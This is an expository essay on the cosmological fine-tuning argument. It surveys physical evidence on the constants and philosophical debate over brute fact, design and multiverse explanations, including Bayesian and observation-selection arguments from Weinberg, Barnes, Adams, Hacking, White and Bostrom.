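# The Fine-Tuning Argument and Observation-Selection Responses to It

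## What fine-tuning for life means and how strong the evidence is

Fine-tuning for life is the claim that life is possible only if some of the constants of nature, the laws of physics or the early conditions of the universe fall in a range that is narrow compared with the values physical theory allows. A universe is life-permitting if its constants, laws and early conditions allow life. The constants are numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory yet derives them, such as the strengths of the forces and the masses of the particles. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, counts 26 of them in the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and of every force except gravity, and cosmology adds several more. Most of them hardly matter for life, which doesn't seem to depend on the mass of the top quark, for example. But some changes to a handful of them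 appear to leave a universe without stars or without chemistry.

The claim that the universe is fine-tuned for life is a claim about sensitivity. It does not imply a tuner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* points out at the start, and it is not yet a claim about improbability. Helbig's *Life, the Multiverse, and Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a pocket watch, which would stop if its parts sat slightly differently, although there is nothing improbable about a working watch. Barnes's *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) adds that the claim does not mean that our universe is the best possible one for life, or that all life must be made of carbon. The lack of an agreed definition of life is a less serious problem than it sounds, because most of the failures that physicists describe are crude. A universe of thin hydrogen gas, for example, has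 too little structure for anything complicated, however one defines life.

### The cosmological constant

The most discussed case is the cosmological constant, which acts as an energy density of empty space. As the universe expands, matter thins out but this energy does not, so it eventually dominates and, if positive, makes the expansion accelerate. In our universe that happened roughly when the Sun formed. With a larger constant, it would have happened earlier.

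The timing matters because galaxies take a while to form. The early universe was almost uniform, with some patches slightly denser than the rest. A dense patch expands along with everything else, but its own gravity slows it down until it stops, falls back on itself and becomes a galaxy. If the energy of empty space takes over before the patch has turned round, the patch keeps expanding and never becomes anything. The physicist Steven Weinberg derived the resulting limit in 1987, in *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*. For a spherical patch whose surroundings have density $\rho$ at some early time, and which exceeds them by $\Delta\rho$, collapse requires

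$$\rho_V < \frac{500}{729}\,\frac{(\Delta\rho)^3}{\rho^2},$$

where $\rho_V$ is the energy density of empty space. Once a galaxy exists, the constant has almost no effect on what goes on inside it, so the limit concerns formation only.

Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, gives a quick way to estimate how large a positive cosmological constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Some galaxies had already formed when the universe was a fifth of its present size and matter was 5³ = 125 times denser than now. A vacuum energy density much below 125 times today's matter density could not have prevented them from forming. The actual vacuum energy density is a little over twice today's matter density, so galaxies could still form if the constant were at least 50 or 60 times larger. Adams puts the limit at about 200 times. A negative constant makes the universe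 recollapse, and one about 100 times the size of ours would do so within roughly a billion years.

These limits are less sharp than they sound, since a universe at Weinberg's limit would still have stars, though fewer than ours. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) modelled how much ordinary matter ever turns into stars under different values of the constant. The share peaks at about 27%, for constants between a hundredth of ours and ours, and drops below 5% only beyond 100 times ours. The decline is so slow that if all non-negative values were equally likely, and observers arose in proportion to stars, half of all observers would measure a constant more than 539 times ours. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018), which used detailed computer simulations,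 found lower totals but a similar relative drop. A constant ten times ours made almost no difference to how much matter gathered into the clumps where galaxies form. At 100 times ours, star formation stalled with 0.5% of ordinary matter in stars, compared with about 4% after 20 billion years with no constant.

A window a few hundred times wider than the actual value looks narrow only in comparison with what theory would lead one to expect. According to quantum theory, fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the energy density of the fluctuations grows as the fourth power of the highest energy included in the calculation. Adams includes energies up to about 100 GeV, where physicists know the theory well, and gets a density about 10⁵⁴ times the observed one. Including energies up to the Planck energy, where gravity should become quantum, gives a density about 10¹²³ times the observed one.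 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a range of 10⁵⁰ to 10¹²³ for this ratio, depending on assumptions. To produce the observed value, large contributions must cancel to fifty decimal places or more.

The particle physicist Victor Stenger, who argued against fine-tuning in *The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning*, thought that an estimate this far from the data is simply wrong and that physicists should wait for the right one. Sorini and colleagues agree that the textbook calculation is deeply flawed, but a more careful one, using the masses of known particles, leaves a discrepancy of much the same size. Barnes adds that vacuum fluctuations measurably shift the energy levels of atoms and that all energy gravitates, so one would need a reason why the fluctuations gravitate inside atoms but not in empty space. Stenger may still turn out to be right, but nobody can yet identify the mistake that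 would explain the discrepancy.

### Nuclear forces and the lumpiness of the early universe

The case for fine-tuning of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has weakened. If the force were 6% to 17% stronger, depending on the model of the nucleus, two protons could bind into a "diproton". If it were 4% to 6% weaker, deuterium, the usual first step from hydrogen to helium, would not hold together. Many earlier authors thought either change would be fatal to life, but Adams reviews calculations showing that stars would still function. With stable diprotons, their cores would run at about 1 million degrees instead of 15 million, and without deuterium, they could produce energy and heavy elements by other routes.

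Some looser limits still hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if the strong force were more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe, and if it were weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few elements beyond hydrogen. The reaction that makes carbon in our stars is more sensitive and tolerates changes of only about 2%, though a slightly different nuclear force could open another path to carbon by making beryllium-8 stable.

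Another example is Q, the relative size of the ripples that grew into galaxies. In our universe, Q is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one part in 50,000. If Q were below about 10⁻⁶, gas would have great difficulty cooling and gathering into stars. If Q were much larger than it is, galaxies would be so dense that passing stars would strip planets from their orbits, and in the extreme much of the matter would end up in huge black holes. Adams puts the life-permitting range at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², which spans four powers of ten. Barnes cites a model of the early universe in which the average Q is far above this range, between 10 and almost 10,000.

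### The dispute over how narrow the ranges are

Stenger also argued, more ambitiously, that the laws of physics could not have been different, because they follow from the requirement that they look the same from every point of view. Barnes replies that this confuses two meanings of "the same", which he separates using Galileo's ship. Two passengers can always translate their descriptions of one cabin into each other. But it is a separate and surprising fact that butterflies in the cabin of a smoothly moving ship fly just as they do in port. The need for objective descriptions guarantees that the passengers can translate, but not that the butterflies will fly this way. The laws of physics record facts of this second kind.

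Stenger's better-known objection is that physicists change one constant while holding the rest fixed, even though a change in another might compensate. Barnes replies with a calculation. Suppose life requires only that the ratio of two constants, x and y, stay within a small fraction ε of its actual value. If x is fixed and y varies over a range as large as its actual value, the life-permitting share of that range is 2ε. If both vary, the life-permitting combinations form a thin wedge running out from the origin, which fills at most about ε of the rectangle of possible values. Varying both constants adds combinations that permit life, but it adds even more that don't. If all values are counted equally, as this calculation assumes, varying one constant at a time overstates the life-permitting share.

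Real cases also involve several conditions at once. Barnes describes a study by Barr and Khan that varied the masses of the up and down quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, over some 60 powers of ten. Nine conditions for life together rule out all but one small region of that range. Adams would drop some of the nine, the old requirements about deuterium and diprotons, so his region is larger, though still a small part of the range. In it, the down quark's mass can vary by a factor of about seven and the up quark's by a factor of more than a thousand.

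Stenger's point is strong for the cosmological constant, because the familiar limit of a few hundred times the observed value holds only if everything else is held fixed. The limit grows as the cube of Q, so each tenfold increase in Q raises it a thousandfold. Adams gets a limit of about 10¹⁰ times the observed value by letting Q rise as far as it can, and 10²² times by also raising the ratio of ordinary matter to light. In that second case, though, galaxies would be so dense that only a fraction of their planetary systems would stay habitable. Even the 10²² limit is 32 powers of ten below the lower of his two theoretical estimates.

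Adams concludes that the constants can vary considerably and still allow life. Most of those he reviews can vary by several powers of ten. He remarks that tuning a radio to an FM station takes a precision of one part in 500, far more than any constant in his table requires. He finds more hierarchical fine-tuning, where a value can vary a lot but must stay far from what theory suggests, than sensitive fine-tuning, where a small change would rule out life.

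Barnes had already given a reason to doubt the radio comparison. If a dart lands 3 mm from the centre of the board, it would be silly to say that the throw needed little accuracy because the dart could have landed twice as far out and still hit the bullseye. The accuracy needed depends on the size of the bullseye compared with the whole area where the dart might have landed. Measuring a constant's life-permitting range against its actual value, or in powers of ten, omits that comparison. Adams has a partial answer: the masses of the six known quarks are spread fairly evenly in powers of ten, so perhaps the possible values of the constants are too. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how those values are distributed. Much of the disagreement is about this distribution. The cosmological constant, for example, looks finely tuned if equal intervals of energy density are given equal weight,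 and much less so if equal powers of ten are. The disagreement also raises the question of whether the constants can have probabilities at all.

Future physics might remove some cases of fine-tuning. Einstein hoped for laws that would allow each constant only one value. So far, however, string theory, which many physicists regard as the best candidate for a complete theory, seems to allow 10⁵⁰⁰ or more versions of low-energy physics, with different constants. Alternatively, a physical process might drive a quantity to a value that permits life. For the universe to last and still form galaxies, its early density had to match a critical value, the one that makes space flat, to about one part in 10⁶⁰. Inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first instant, would flatten space and drive the density to that value. Barnes doubts that similar processes will explain the constants. The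 critical density is special in physics for reasons unrelated to life, and it happens to fall within the life-permitting range. No known value of that kind falls within the ranges for the quark masses or the forces, so there is no known value for a process to drive them toward. Inflation may also need fine-tuned conditions of its own, and Helbig argues that flatness was never a puzzle.

### Evidence and selection effects

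If at least some fine-tuning survives, one can ask what it is evidence for. Philosophers usually treat this with Bayes's theorem, which needs three terms. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. Take a bag of 100 coins, 99 of them fair and one with heads on both sides. You draw a coin and toss it ten times, and it lands heads every time. The prior for the two-headed coin was 1 in 100. The likelihood of ten heads is 1 for that coin and 1/1024 for a fair one. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods gives

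$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{1/1024}\approx 10.3,$$

or a posterior of about 91%. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, by however little. The first head already confirmed that the coin was two-headed, but only from 1% to about 2%.

How you obtain evidence can change its likelihood under each hypothesis. Suppose you fish a lake with a net that lets any fish shorter than ten centimetres slip through, and every fish you catch is longer than that. You would have caught only longer fish whether or not the lake had small ones, so the catch is equally likely on both hypotheses and favours neither. This is an observation selection effect, a limit on what can be observed that comes from how observations are made. Observers are subject to one because they must exist to observe anything, so whatever universes there are, any observer will find a life-permitting one.

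However, a selection effect does not explain the thing selected. Barnes gives the example of quasars, the very distant and very bright centres of some galaxies. Astronomers could not have seen them at that distance if they were dim, but they are bright because matter falls into enormous black holes. In the same way, the fact that nobody could observe a lifeless universe does not explain why a universe with life exists.

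People have drawn three main conclusions from fine-tuning for life. The brute-fact response is that there is one universe, its constants have the values they have, and nothing further needs explaining. The design hypothesis (D) is that some agent or purposive principle selected the universe's properties. The multiverse hypothesis (M) is that there are many actual universes whose constants differ, and that observers could only find themselves in a life-permitting one.

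## Brute fact or design, if there is only one universe

If there is only one universe and no undiscovered law fixes its constants, then either they have life-permitting values for no reason or something selected them. The first answer, that the values are a brute fact, is the most popular in surveys, though most people choose something else. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) polled a single 2024 conference on black holes with 151 participants. Of the 79 who gave a single answer about the constants, 26 (33%) chose brute fact, 19 (24%) selection in a multiverse and 2 (3%) an intelligent designer. In an earlier survey of philosophers, 32% chose brute fact. The *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) asked physicists a similar question and got 1,665 answers, with 26% for brute fact, 20% for a multiverse and 9% for a designer.

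### The case for a brute fact

Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, but people usually don't think the one they get needs explaining, since some sequence had to come up. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took the same view of the universe, writing that something has to happen and that one could marvel at the improbability of any outcome (quoted in Nick Bostrom's *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, 2002). The philosophers Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson defended a similar position in 1998. They are right at least that improbability alone doesn't show that something needs explaining.

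Cory Juhl argued in 2006 that nearly everything larger than microscopic is "causally ramified", meaning that it depends on a large and varied collection of independent facts. We should therefore expect life to depend sensitively on the constants. Pebbles do too, but nobody bases a fine-tuning argument on them. Juhl's argument explains why life has demanding requirements, but not why the universe meets them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Juhl takes it as known that life exists, whereas those who find fine-tuning surprising set that knowledge aside and ask what they would have expected without it. The pebble example is still a good challenge, because if a universe that permits pebbles is improbable too, proponents of the fine-tuning argument need a reason to single out life.

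McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, question whether a narrow life-permitting range implies a low probability. Suppose a constant could have any value from 0 to *M*, and intervals of equal width are equally probable. A life-permitting range of width *w* then has probability *w*/*M*. As *M* grows without limit, this probability goes to zero, but so does the probability of a range a trillion times wider. So if the constant has no maximum, a universe that tolerated enormous changes would be just as improbable as a finely tuned one. Giving every interval of width *w* the same positive probability doesn't help, because the total would then be infinite instead of 1.

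Colyvan, Garfield and Priest make the same objection in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (2005). They add that appealing to physical probability does not answer it. Anything that conflicts with the actual laws and constants is physically impossible on the usual definition, so the actual constants have a physical probability of 1.

Barnes (2020) replies that the range isn't unbounded, because current theories are mathematically well defined only up to the Planck scale, which leaves a huge but finite range for particle masses. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, answers that it is unclear whether this is the right cut-off, or whether all the values below it are equally probable. In *Fine tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* (2018), Barnes also argues that the problem arises in testing any theory with free parameters, not just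 in fine-tuning arguments, and that physicists test such theories all the time.

Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, instead treats the probabilities as degrees of belief. You can then have a degree of belief that the universe would permit life without first distributing probability over every value of every constant. McGrew and colleagues had anticipated this approach and thought an argument based on people's varying sense of what is reasonable would be "effectively forceless". Monton replies that reasonable people agree about a great many such judgements.

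The objection from unbounded ranges defeats one way of calculating the probability of a life-permitting universe, so a figure such as 1 in 10²⁰ is partly a judgement, not just a result from physics. The objection does not show that the probability is high.

### Straws and surprise

Peter van Inwagen thought the coin-toss argument "annoyingly obtuse" and answered it with a thought experiment about drawing straws. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and unless it is the shortest, someone will kill you before you can notice. You draw the shortest straw and survive. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, this outcome is exactly as improbable as any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses. Yet van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that somebody rigged the draw.

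Carlson and Olsson objected that you could have thought about surviving before you drew, whereas nobody could have thought about life before there was any. Bostrom changes the story to remove this difference. In an otherwise lifeless universe, a simple machine draws a straw at random, and a person who has been unconscious since the beginning of time wakes only if it draws the shortest one. Bostrom's intuition is that she too should find the result surprising, though he admits this case is less obvious than the original.

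Paul Horwich proposed a test that separates surprising events from merely improbable ones. Let C be what we believe about how an event E came about, and K some alternative account. E is surprising if it meets four conditions:

- $P(E)\approx 0$: E seemed very improbable.
- $P(C\mid E)\ll P(C)$: learning E makes C much less probable.
- $P(E\mid K)\approx 1$: the alternative would make E almost certain.
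- $P(K)$ is small, but not too small.

A run of 100 heads passes because a two-headed coin would guarantee it and such coins exist. A device built to produce a particular patternless sequence would guarantee that sequence too, but a device might equally have been built to produce any of about 10³⁰ sequences, so the prior for this one is far too small and the sequence fails. This is a good answer to Gould's argument as it stands, because two outcomes can be equally improbable by chance and still differ in how plausible their other explanations are.

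The test has exceptions. George Schlesinger imagined a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, the only buildings one man owned. This coincidence is surprising even though we can think of no alternative explanation.

Bostrom mainly objects that the test cannot show that fine-tuning is surprising without assuming the point in dispute. Let K be a multiverse varied enough to make a life-permitting universe almost certain. Suppose our universe had contained only some particular pattern of radiation. That would have been improbable too, and if K also made it almost certain and it counted equally against chance, it would be just as surprising by the test. To avoid this, one needs an argument that K makes life-permitting universes more likely than radiation-filled ones. But anyone who has that argument can put the probabilities straight into Bayes's theorem without mentioning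 surprise, as Bostrom does.

A designer might want life and have no interest in radiation or pebbles, so the design hypothesis at least has a simple reason for treating the two universes differently. Fumagalli (2025) relies partly on similar reasoning in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*. If a monkey typed the 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, we would suspect human interference, although every other string of that length is equally improbable by chance. Fumagalli adds that intelligent life has a value that pebbles lack. John Earman had mocked such reasoning by imagining mud worms who marvel that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. Fumagalli replies that the ability to make moral decisions or explore the cosmos is valuable in any species. Even so, value affects the probabilities only if something responsive to value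 may have set the constants, which helps the design hypothesis more than it helps the hypothesis of an undiscovered law.

Defenders of the brute-fact response also point out that every explanation ends in something unexplained. Fumagalli accepts this but thinks it a poor reason to stop at an enormous coincidence when plausible alternatives exist. His alternatives include future physics, design and a multiverse, so his argument gives us a reason to look for an explanation, but not to believe any particular one.

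### The design argument in odds form

Let E now be the statement that our universe is life-permitting, and C the hypothesis that there is one universe whose constants have their values by chance. The design argument compares D with C:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid C)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(C)}.$$

Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose you start out thinking design very unlikely, with prior odds of one to a million. You also doubt that a designer would make a life-permitting universe, and put that likelihood at only 10⁻⁹. But you put the likelihood on chance at 10⁻²⁰. Then

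$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-20}}\times 10^{-6}=10^{5},$$

so the posterior odds are 100,000 to 1 for design. Michael Rota makes the same point about the second number: even one in a billion is enough for a strong argument if life is improbable enough without a designer.

The result depends heavily on the probability of E given chance. If that probability were 10⁻¹⁵, the posterior odds would be even. At 10⁻⁹, E would not favour design, and at 10⁻³ it would be strong evidence against design. For a single constant, assigning equal probability to equal intervals of possible values rather than to equal powers of ten can easily change the figure by that much.

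New physics could also change our estimate of how improbable the constants are. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli noticed that the orbits of the six known planets all lay within about seven degrees of one another, and calculated that the odds against this happening by chance were hundreds of thousands to one. He was right to reject chance, but the orbits turned out to be aligned because planets form together in a rotating disc. His calculation had treated the orbits as independent because nobody yet knew what connected them. The constants may also be connected in a way we don't know about.

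### Whether our own existence can be evidence

Elliott Sober objects that the argument leaves out an observation selection effect. He thinks we should calculate both likelihoods given that we exist and that, if we exist, the constants must be right. The likelihood of E is then 1 on both design and chance, so the odds stay at one to a million.

John Leslie's firing squad is the standard counterexample. A prisoner hears all the marksmen fire and survives. He could not have observed his own death, so by Sober's reasoning his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to miss. That seems plainly wrong. Jonathan Weisberg argues that Sober adds too much to the background information. The selection effect is only the conditional claim that *if* we exist, the constants must be right. It doesn't include the fact that we exist, and without that fact neither likelihood has to be 1. Similarly,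 a fishing net's mesh can ensure that any fish caught is long without ensuring that one is caught.

According to Monton, Sober agrees that the prisoner should suspect something, but says this is because we know how marksmen behave, whereas we have no such knowledge about universes. That is a serious point, but it concerns where the probabilities come from and has little to do with selection effects.

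In Monton's own example, God tells you that he picked a whole number from 1 to 20 at random. For 1 to 9, he made a lifeless universe and put a black ball in a box, and for 10, a lifeless universe and a white ball. For 11 to 19, he made a life-permitting universe and put a white ball in the box, and for 20, a life-permitting universe and a black ball. Since you are alive, the number was at least 11, and the probability that the ball is white rises from 50% to 90%. The fact that your universe permits life is therefore evidence about the ball, even though you could not have observed a lifeless universe.

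A related difficulty is that we have always known that life exists. If you are already certain of a piece of evidence, learning it can't change your probability for anything else. This is the problem of old evidence, and it arises throughout science. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still counted it in the theory's favour. A common solution is to ask what probabilities you would have if you didn't know the evidence. Here that means imagining that you don't know that you exist, which is strange but perhaps not impossible.

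Monton thinks this solution preserves the form of the design argument but weakens it. If you set aside your knowledge that life exists, you must also set aside every reason for believing in God that depends on that knowledge, such as the Bible's accounts of Jesus or the existence of consciousness. The prior odds therefore have to rest on things like the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God alone. Someone who had already used the existence of living things to set odds of one to a million would be counting the same evidence twice.

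How much fine-tuning supports design also depends on what you imagine not knowing. The discovery that few values of the constants permit life matters a great deal if you start out knowing the laws but not the constants. It hardly matters if you start out knowing what particles there are but not the laws, because you already know that most ways of arranging things would be lifeless. Monton sees nothing irrational in choosing the second starting point.

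John Roberts and Roger White avoid the problem by using different evidence. They take the existence of life as known, and treat as new the discovery that the laws are *stringent*, meaning they allow life only for a narrow range of constants. This fits the history better, since physicists discovered the stringency, not the existence of life. White's version assumes that stringent laws would be no evidence against design for someone who didn't know that life exists. Weisberg disagrees, and much of the dispute is about whether a designer who could choose the laws would choose stringent or less stringent ones.

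### What a designer would want

The remaining number in the example is the likelihood of a life-permitting universe given design. Richard Swinburne argues that it is fairly high if the designer is the God of traditional theism, because a perfectly good being would have reason to create a world with creatures like us. Sober replies that we judge what designers would do from our experience of human beings, so the less a designer resembles a human, the less we can say about what it would do. Jan Narveson adds that theists are inconsistent if they claim to know what God would do here, since they often answer that God's ways are mysterious when asked why God permits suffering.

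John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, like Rota, respond that the probability of a life-permitting universe given design can be very small. With the other numbers as they are, design comes out ahead of chance if that probability is above 10⁻¹⁴, and they think putting it lower would take extraordinary confidence that God is indifferent to life. Neil Manson has defended Sober and Narveson against this reply. Their objection is that the probability is inscrutable, and someone who thinks no number is justified has not agreed to one above 10⁻¹⁴. *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (Donahue, 2024) calls this the divine psychology objection.

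One could instead build the motive into the hypothesis by defining the designer as a being who wants life and can produce it. The likelihood then rises to 1, but if only one in a billion possible designers would want life, the prior odds drop from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. The posterior odds are 100,000 to 1, as before. The redefinition moves the uncertainty about a designer's motives from the likelihood to the prior without reducing it.

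The odds in the example compare design only with chance in a single universe. Even with correct numbers, they would not make design probable overall if a multiverse accounted for the same evidence and had a higher prior.

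## The case that fine-tuning is no evidence for other universes

For people who think fine-tuning needs explaining, the main alternative to design is a multiverse. If there are enough universes and their constants vary enough, at least one of them will probably permit life, just as someone who rolls two dice all evening will probably get a double six. Observers will then see a life-permitting universe, however rare such universes are. As Bostrom points out in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, this explanation requires the other universes to actually exist, not just to be possible.

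The probability that some universe permits life is close to 1 if there is a large and varied multiverse, and tiny if there is only one universe. By Bayes's theorem, the existence of a life-permitting universe therefore makes a multiverse more probable than a single universe, unless the prior odds against a multiverse are similarly large. Ian Hacking and Roger White, the best-known critics of this inference, accept that a large multiverse would probably contain life somewhere. But they deny that finding life in our own universe is a reason to believe in a multiverse, although Hacking makes an exception for one kind.

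### The inflationary multiverse

The multiverse that physicists most often have in mind combines inflation with string theory. In many models, inflation always continues somewhere, because space expands faster than the field driving the expansion decays. This is called eternal inflation. Inflation ends only in scattered regions, which then expand more slowly. Each such region is a "bubble universe", and ours is one of them. Most models of eternal inflation produce infinitely many bubbles.

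Eternal inflation alone would not explain fine-tuning, because every bubble might have the same constants. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, describes how string theory could supply the variation. In string theory, matter consists of tiny vibrating strings, and the particles and forces depend on the shape of the extra, curled-up dimensions in which the strings vibrate. The theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ versions of physics, each corresponding to a different shape. If the enormous energies of inflation set the shape of these dimensions more or less at random, different bubbles end up with different physics. But eternal inflation and string theory could both be true even if the extra dimensions had the same shape in every bubble, and Goff notes that no direct evidence favours varied bubbles over uniform ones.

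Physicists could still come to believe in varied bubbles for reasons unrelated to life, for example if a well-tested theory implied them. Neither Hacking's objection nor White's would apply to that separate argument.

### Hacking's gambler

Hacking set out his objection in *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (1987). A gambler walks into a room just as someone is about to roll a pair of dice, and a bystander offers him a bet on whether this is the first roll of the evening or one of many. The gambler asks to see the result before betting, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls. This is a mistake, because the roll he saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first or the hundredth.

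Hacking directed his argument at the physicist John Wheeler's idea that universes follow one another in time. Each begins with a big bang and ends in a collapse, which rebounds into another big bang with new, random constants. Hacking argued that someone who infers from our universe's fine-tuning that many others came before it is reasoning like the gambler.

However, Hacking thought the inference works for a multiverse containing every possible big-bang universe, a view he attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter. If all possible universes exist, then ours must, and "nothing is left to chance". Wheeler's series makes a universe like ours only probable.

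Bostrom and White both reject this exception, for opposite reasons. Bostrom replies that a long enough Wheeler series can make a universe like ours as close to certain as you like. If the series never ends and each universe has the same small chance of being like ours, the probability that at least one will be is 1. It would be odd if the explanation worked perfectly when a universe like ours is guaranteed and failed completely when it is almost certain. Bostrom concludes that the inference works in both cases. White thinks it fails in both, because even if there is a universe for each possible set of constants, so that some universe is bound to permit life, it doesn't follow that ours is the one. Hacking's exception makes sense only if a universe is nothing more than its set of constants, so that it could not have had different ones.

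### This universe or some universe

Hacking also gave a rule that explains the gambler's error. The fact to be explained must be the most specific version of what we know. Suppose John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is ravaging the Gulf of Mexico. Then it is also true that he drowned either in Lake Ontario or in the Gulf. The hurricane might be the best explanation of that less specific fact, but we wouldn't blame it for John's death if we knew he drowned in Lake Ontario.

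White turned this into a formal argument in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000), and Phil Dowe had argued along similar lines in 1998. Suppose a big bang can produce *n* equally probable combinations of constants and early conditions, only one of which permits life. Let α be a name for our universe. White then distinguishes two statements:

- E: α is life-permitting.
- E′: some universe is life-permitting.

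More universes mean more chances for E′ to be true. But White compares the births of universes to independent rolls of a die, and on that assumption the others have no effect on α. So

$$P(E'\mid M)>P(E'\mid \neg M),\qquad P(E\mid M)=P(E\mid \neg M)=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The difference can be very large. Suppose each universe has a 1 in 36 chance of permitting life, and that we start out thinking it equally probable that there is one universe or 25. If there is one, E′ has a probability of 1/36, or about 0.028. If there are 25, its probability is

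$$1-\left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{25}\approx 0.506.$$

Learning E′ would therefore raise the probability of 25 universes from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.506}{0.506+0.028}\approx 0.95.$$

The probability of E, by contrast, is 1/36 in either case, so learning E leaves the probability of 25 universes at 0.5.

We know both E and E′, since E implies E′. White says we should use E, because the requirement of total evidence tells us to reason from everything we know and not from a weaker consequence of it. In his example, White feels sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking wouldn't make White sick, but it would make it more likely that *someone* in the room feels sick, and White knows that someone does, because he does. This is no reason to think that Adam was drinking. Some philosophers have challenged the requirement. Bostrom accepts it but argues from a symmetry between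 universes that E, like E′, favours a multiverse.

White's calculation assumes that α exists. Cory Juhl and Graham Oppy object that the more universes there are, the more likely α is to be among them. Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust replied in White's defence in 2007 that he was evaluating an argument from fine-tuning, not from the mere existence of our universe. That seems right. If the existence of α favours a multiverse, it would do so even if α contained nothing but radiation, so the narrowness of the life-permitting ranges would be irrelevant. Goff denies that the existence of α favours a multiverse at all. He argues that there are infinitely many possible universes, so the probability that α is among any finite number of actual ones is zero. This argument is less secure for eternal inflation, where the number of actual universes may be infinite.

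The name α also causes trouble because we introduced it for the universe we live in, so we already know something about what it refers to. In 2003 White restated the argument in the first person, asking whether *I* am more likely to make a given observation if there are many universes. Several critics have since argued that this version favours a multiverse. *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends White's conclusion by going back to "this universe". If I know that I exist in a fine-tuned universe, I also know that I exist, that this universe exists and that it is fine-tuned. The paper treats the existence of this universe as background and builds a model of reasoning with words like "I" and "this" in which White's objection holds. The model shows that White's view can be held coherently, but not that the rival ways of reasoning are mistaken.

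### Two sleepers

In 1988 John Leslie, P. J. McGrath and M. A. B. Whitaker independently replied to Hacking that his gambler faces no observation selection effect. The gambler could have walked in on any result, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a lifeless universe. All three thought a better analogy for fine-tuning was a gambler who has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. When he is let in, he has good reason to think there have been many rolls.

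White agrees that the gambler outside the door reasons well but doubts that we are in his position. The dispute comes down to two cases, which Goff compares. In the first, from McGrath, Jane falls asleep before an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. She will wake if and only if at least one of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can infer that there were probably several players. If one player and 25 players were equally probable beforehand, 25 players now have a probability of about 95%, by the same calculation as for E′.

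In White's own case, there may be many sleepers, each with a partner who rolls two dice once, and each sleeper wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Suppose one sleeper, Jane, wakes. Her partner had a 1 in 36 chance of rolling a double six however many other sleepers there were, so her waking does not make it more probable that there are 25 sleepers.

Jane could not have observed a failure in either case, so both involve a selection effect. But in McGrath's case any double six would have woken her, while in White's a double six by someone else's partner would have woken someone else. White accepts that if we exist, some universe must be life-permitting. He denies the converse, that if some universe is life-permitting, we must exist. If another universe had been habitable and ours had not, somebody else might have existed, but we would not. As he puts it, "it is not as though we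 were disembodied spirits" waiting for a big bang to provide us with a home.

This is hard to deny as a claim about who would have existed. Your parents met in this universe, and life in a different one would not have produced you. It is less clear that this settles what you should believe when you find that you exist, and much of the later debate is about that. *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (Boyce 2025) revisits the analogies that defenders of the multiverse inference rely on.

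Some people object to the sleeper cases because Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we exist only because of how our universe turned out. Goff responds with a case in which Jane learns that she was born through IVF and that the doctor fertilised the egg only because two dice came up double six. She concludes that many other doctors must have rolled dice in the same way for other eggs. Goff thinks this is plainly a bad inference, because nothing other doctors did could have affected her chances of being conceived.

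People often respond by supposing that Jane's doctor might have rolled the dice repeatedly for the same egg. In that case, Jane would have reason to suspect many rolls. But this corresponds to one universe that had many attempts at getting its constants right, not to many universes with one attempt each.

The IVF case removes the difference in timing but doesn't settle the dispute. Anyone who thinks your own existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist will say that Jane does have some evidence of other doctors.

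### Less surprising but no more probable

A multiverse seems to make fine-tuning much less puzzling. White's explanation is that a hypothesis can make an event less surprising even though the event doesn't confirm it. If you are alone in a forest and a stray bullet hits you, that is astonishingly bad luck. It would be less astonishing if you were in a large crowd, because the bullet was likely to hit someone and it might as well have been you. But if it is pitch dark and you don't know whether anyone else is there, being shot gives you no reason to think that you are in a crowd, because a bullet fired at random was no more likely to hit *you* if other people were around.

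This also bears on Horwich's test for surprise, which requires an alternative hypothesis that would make the event almost certain. A multiverse makes it almost certain that some universe permits life, but if White is right, the probability that ours does is still 1/*n*.

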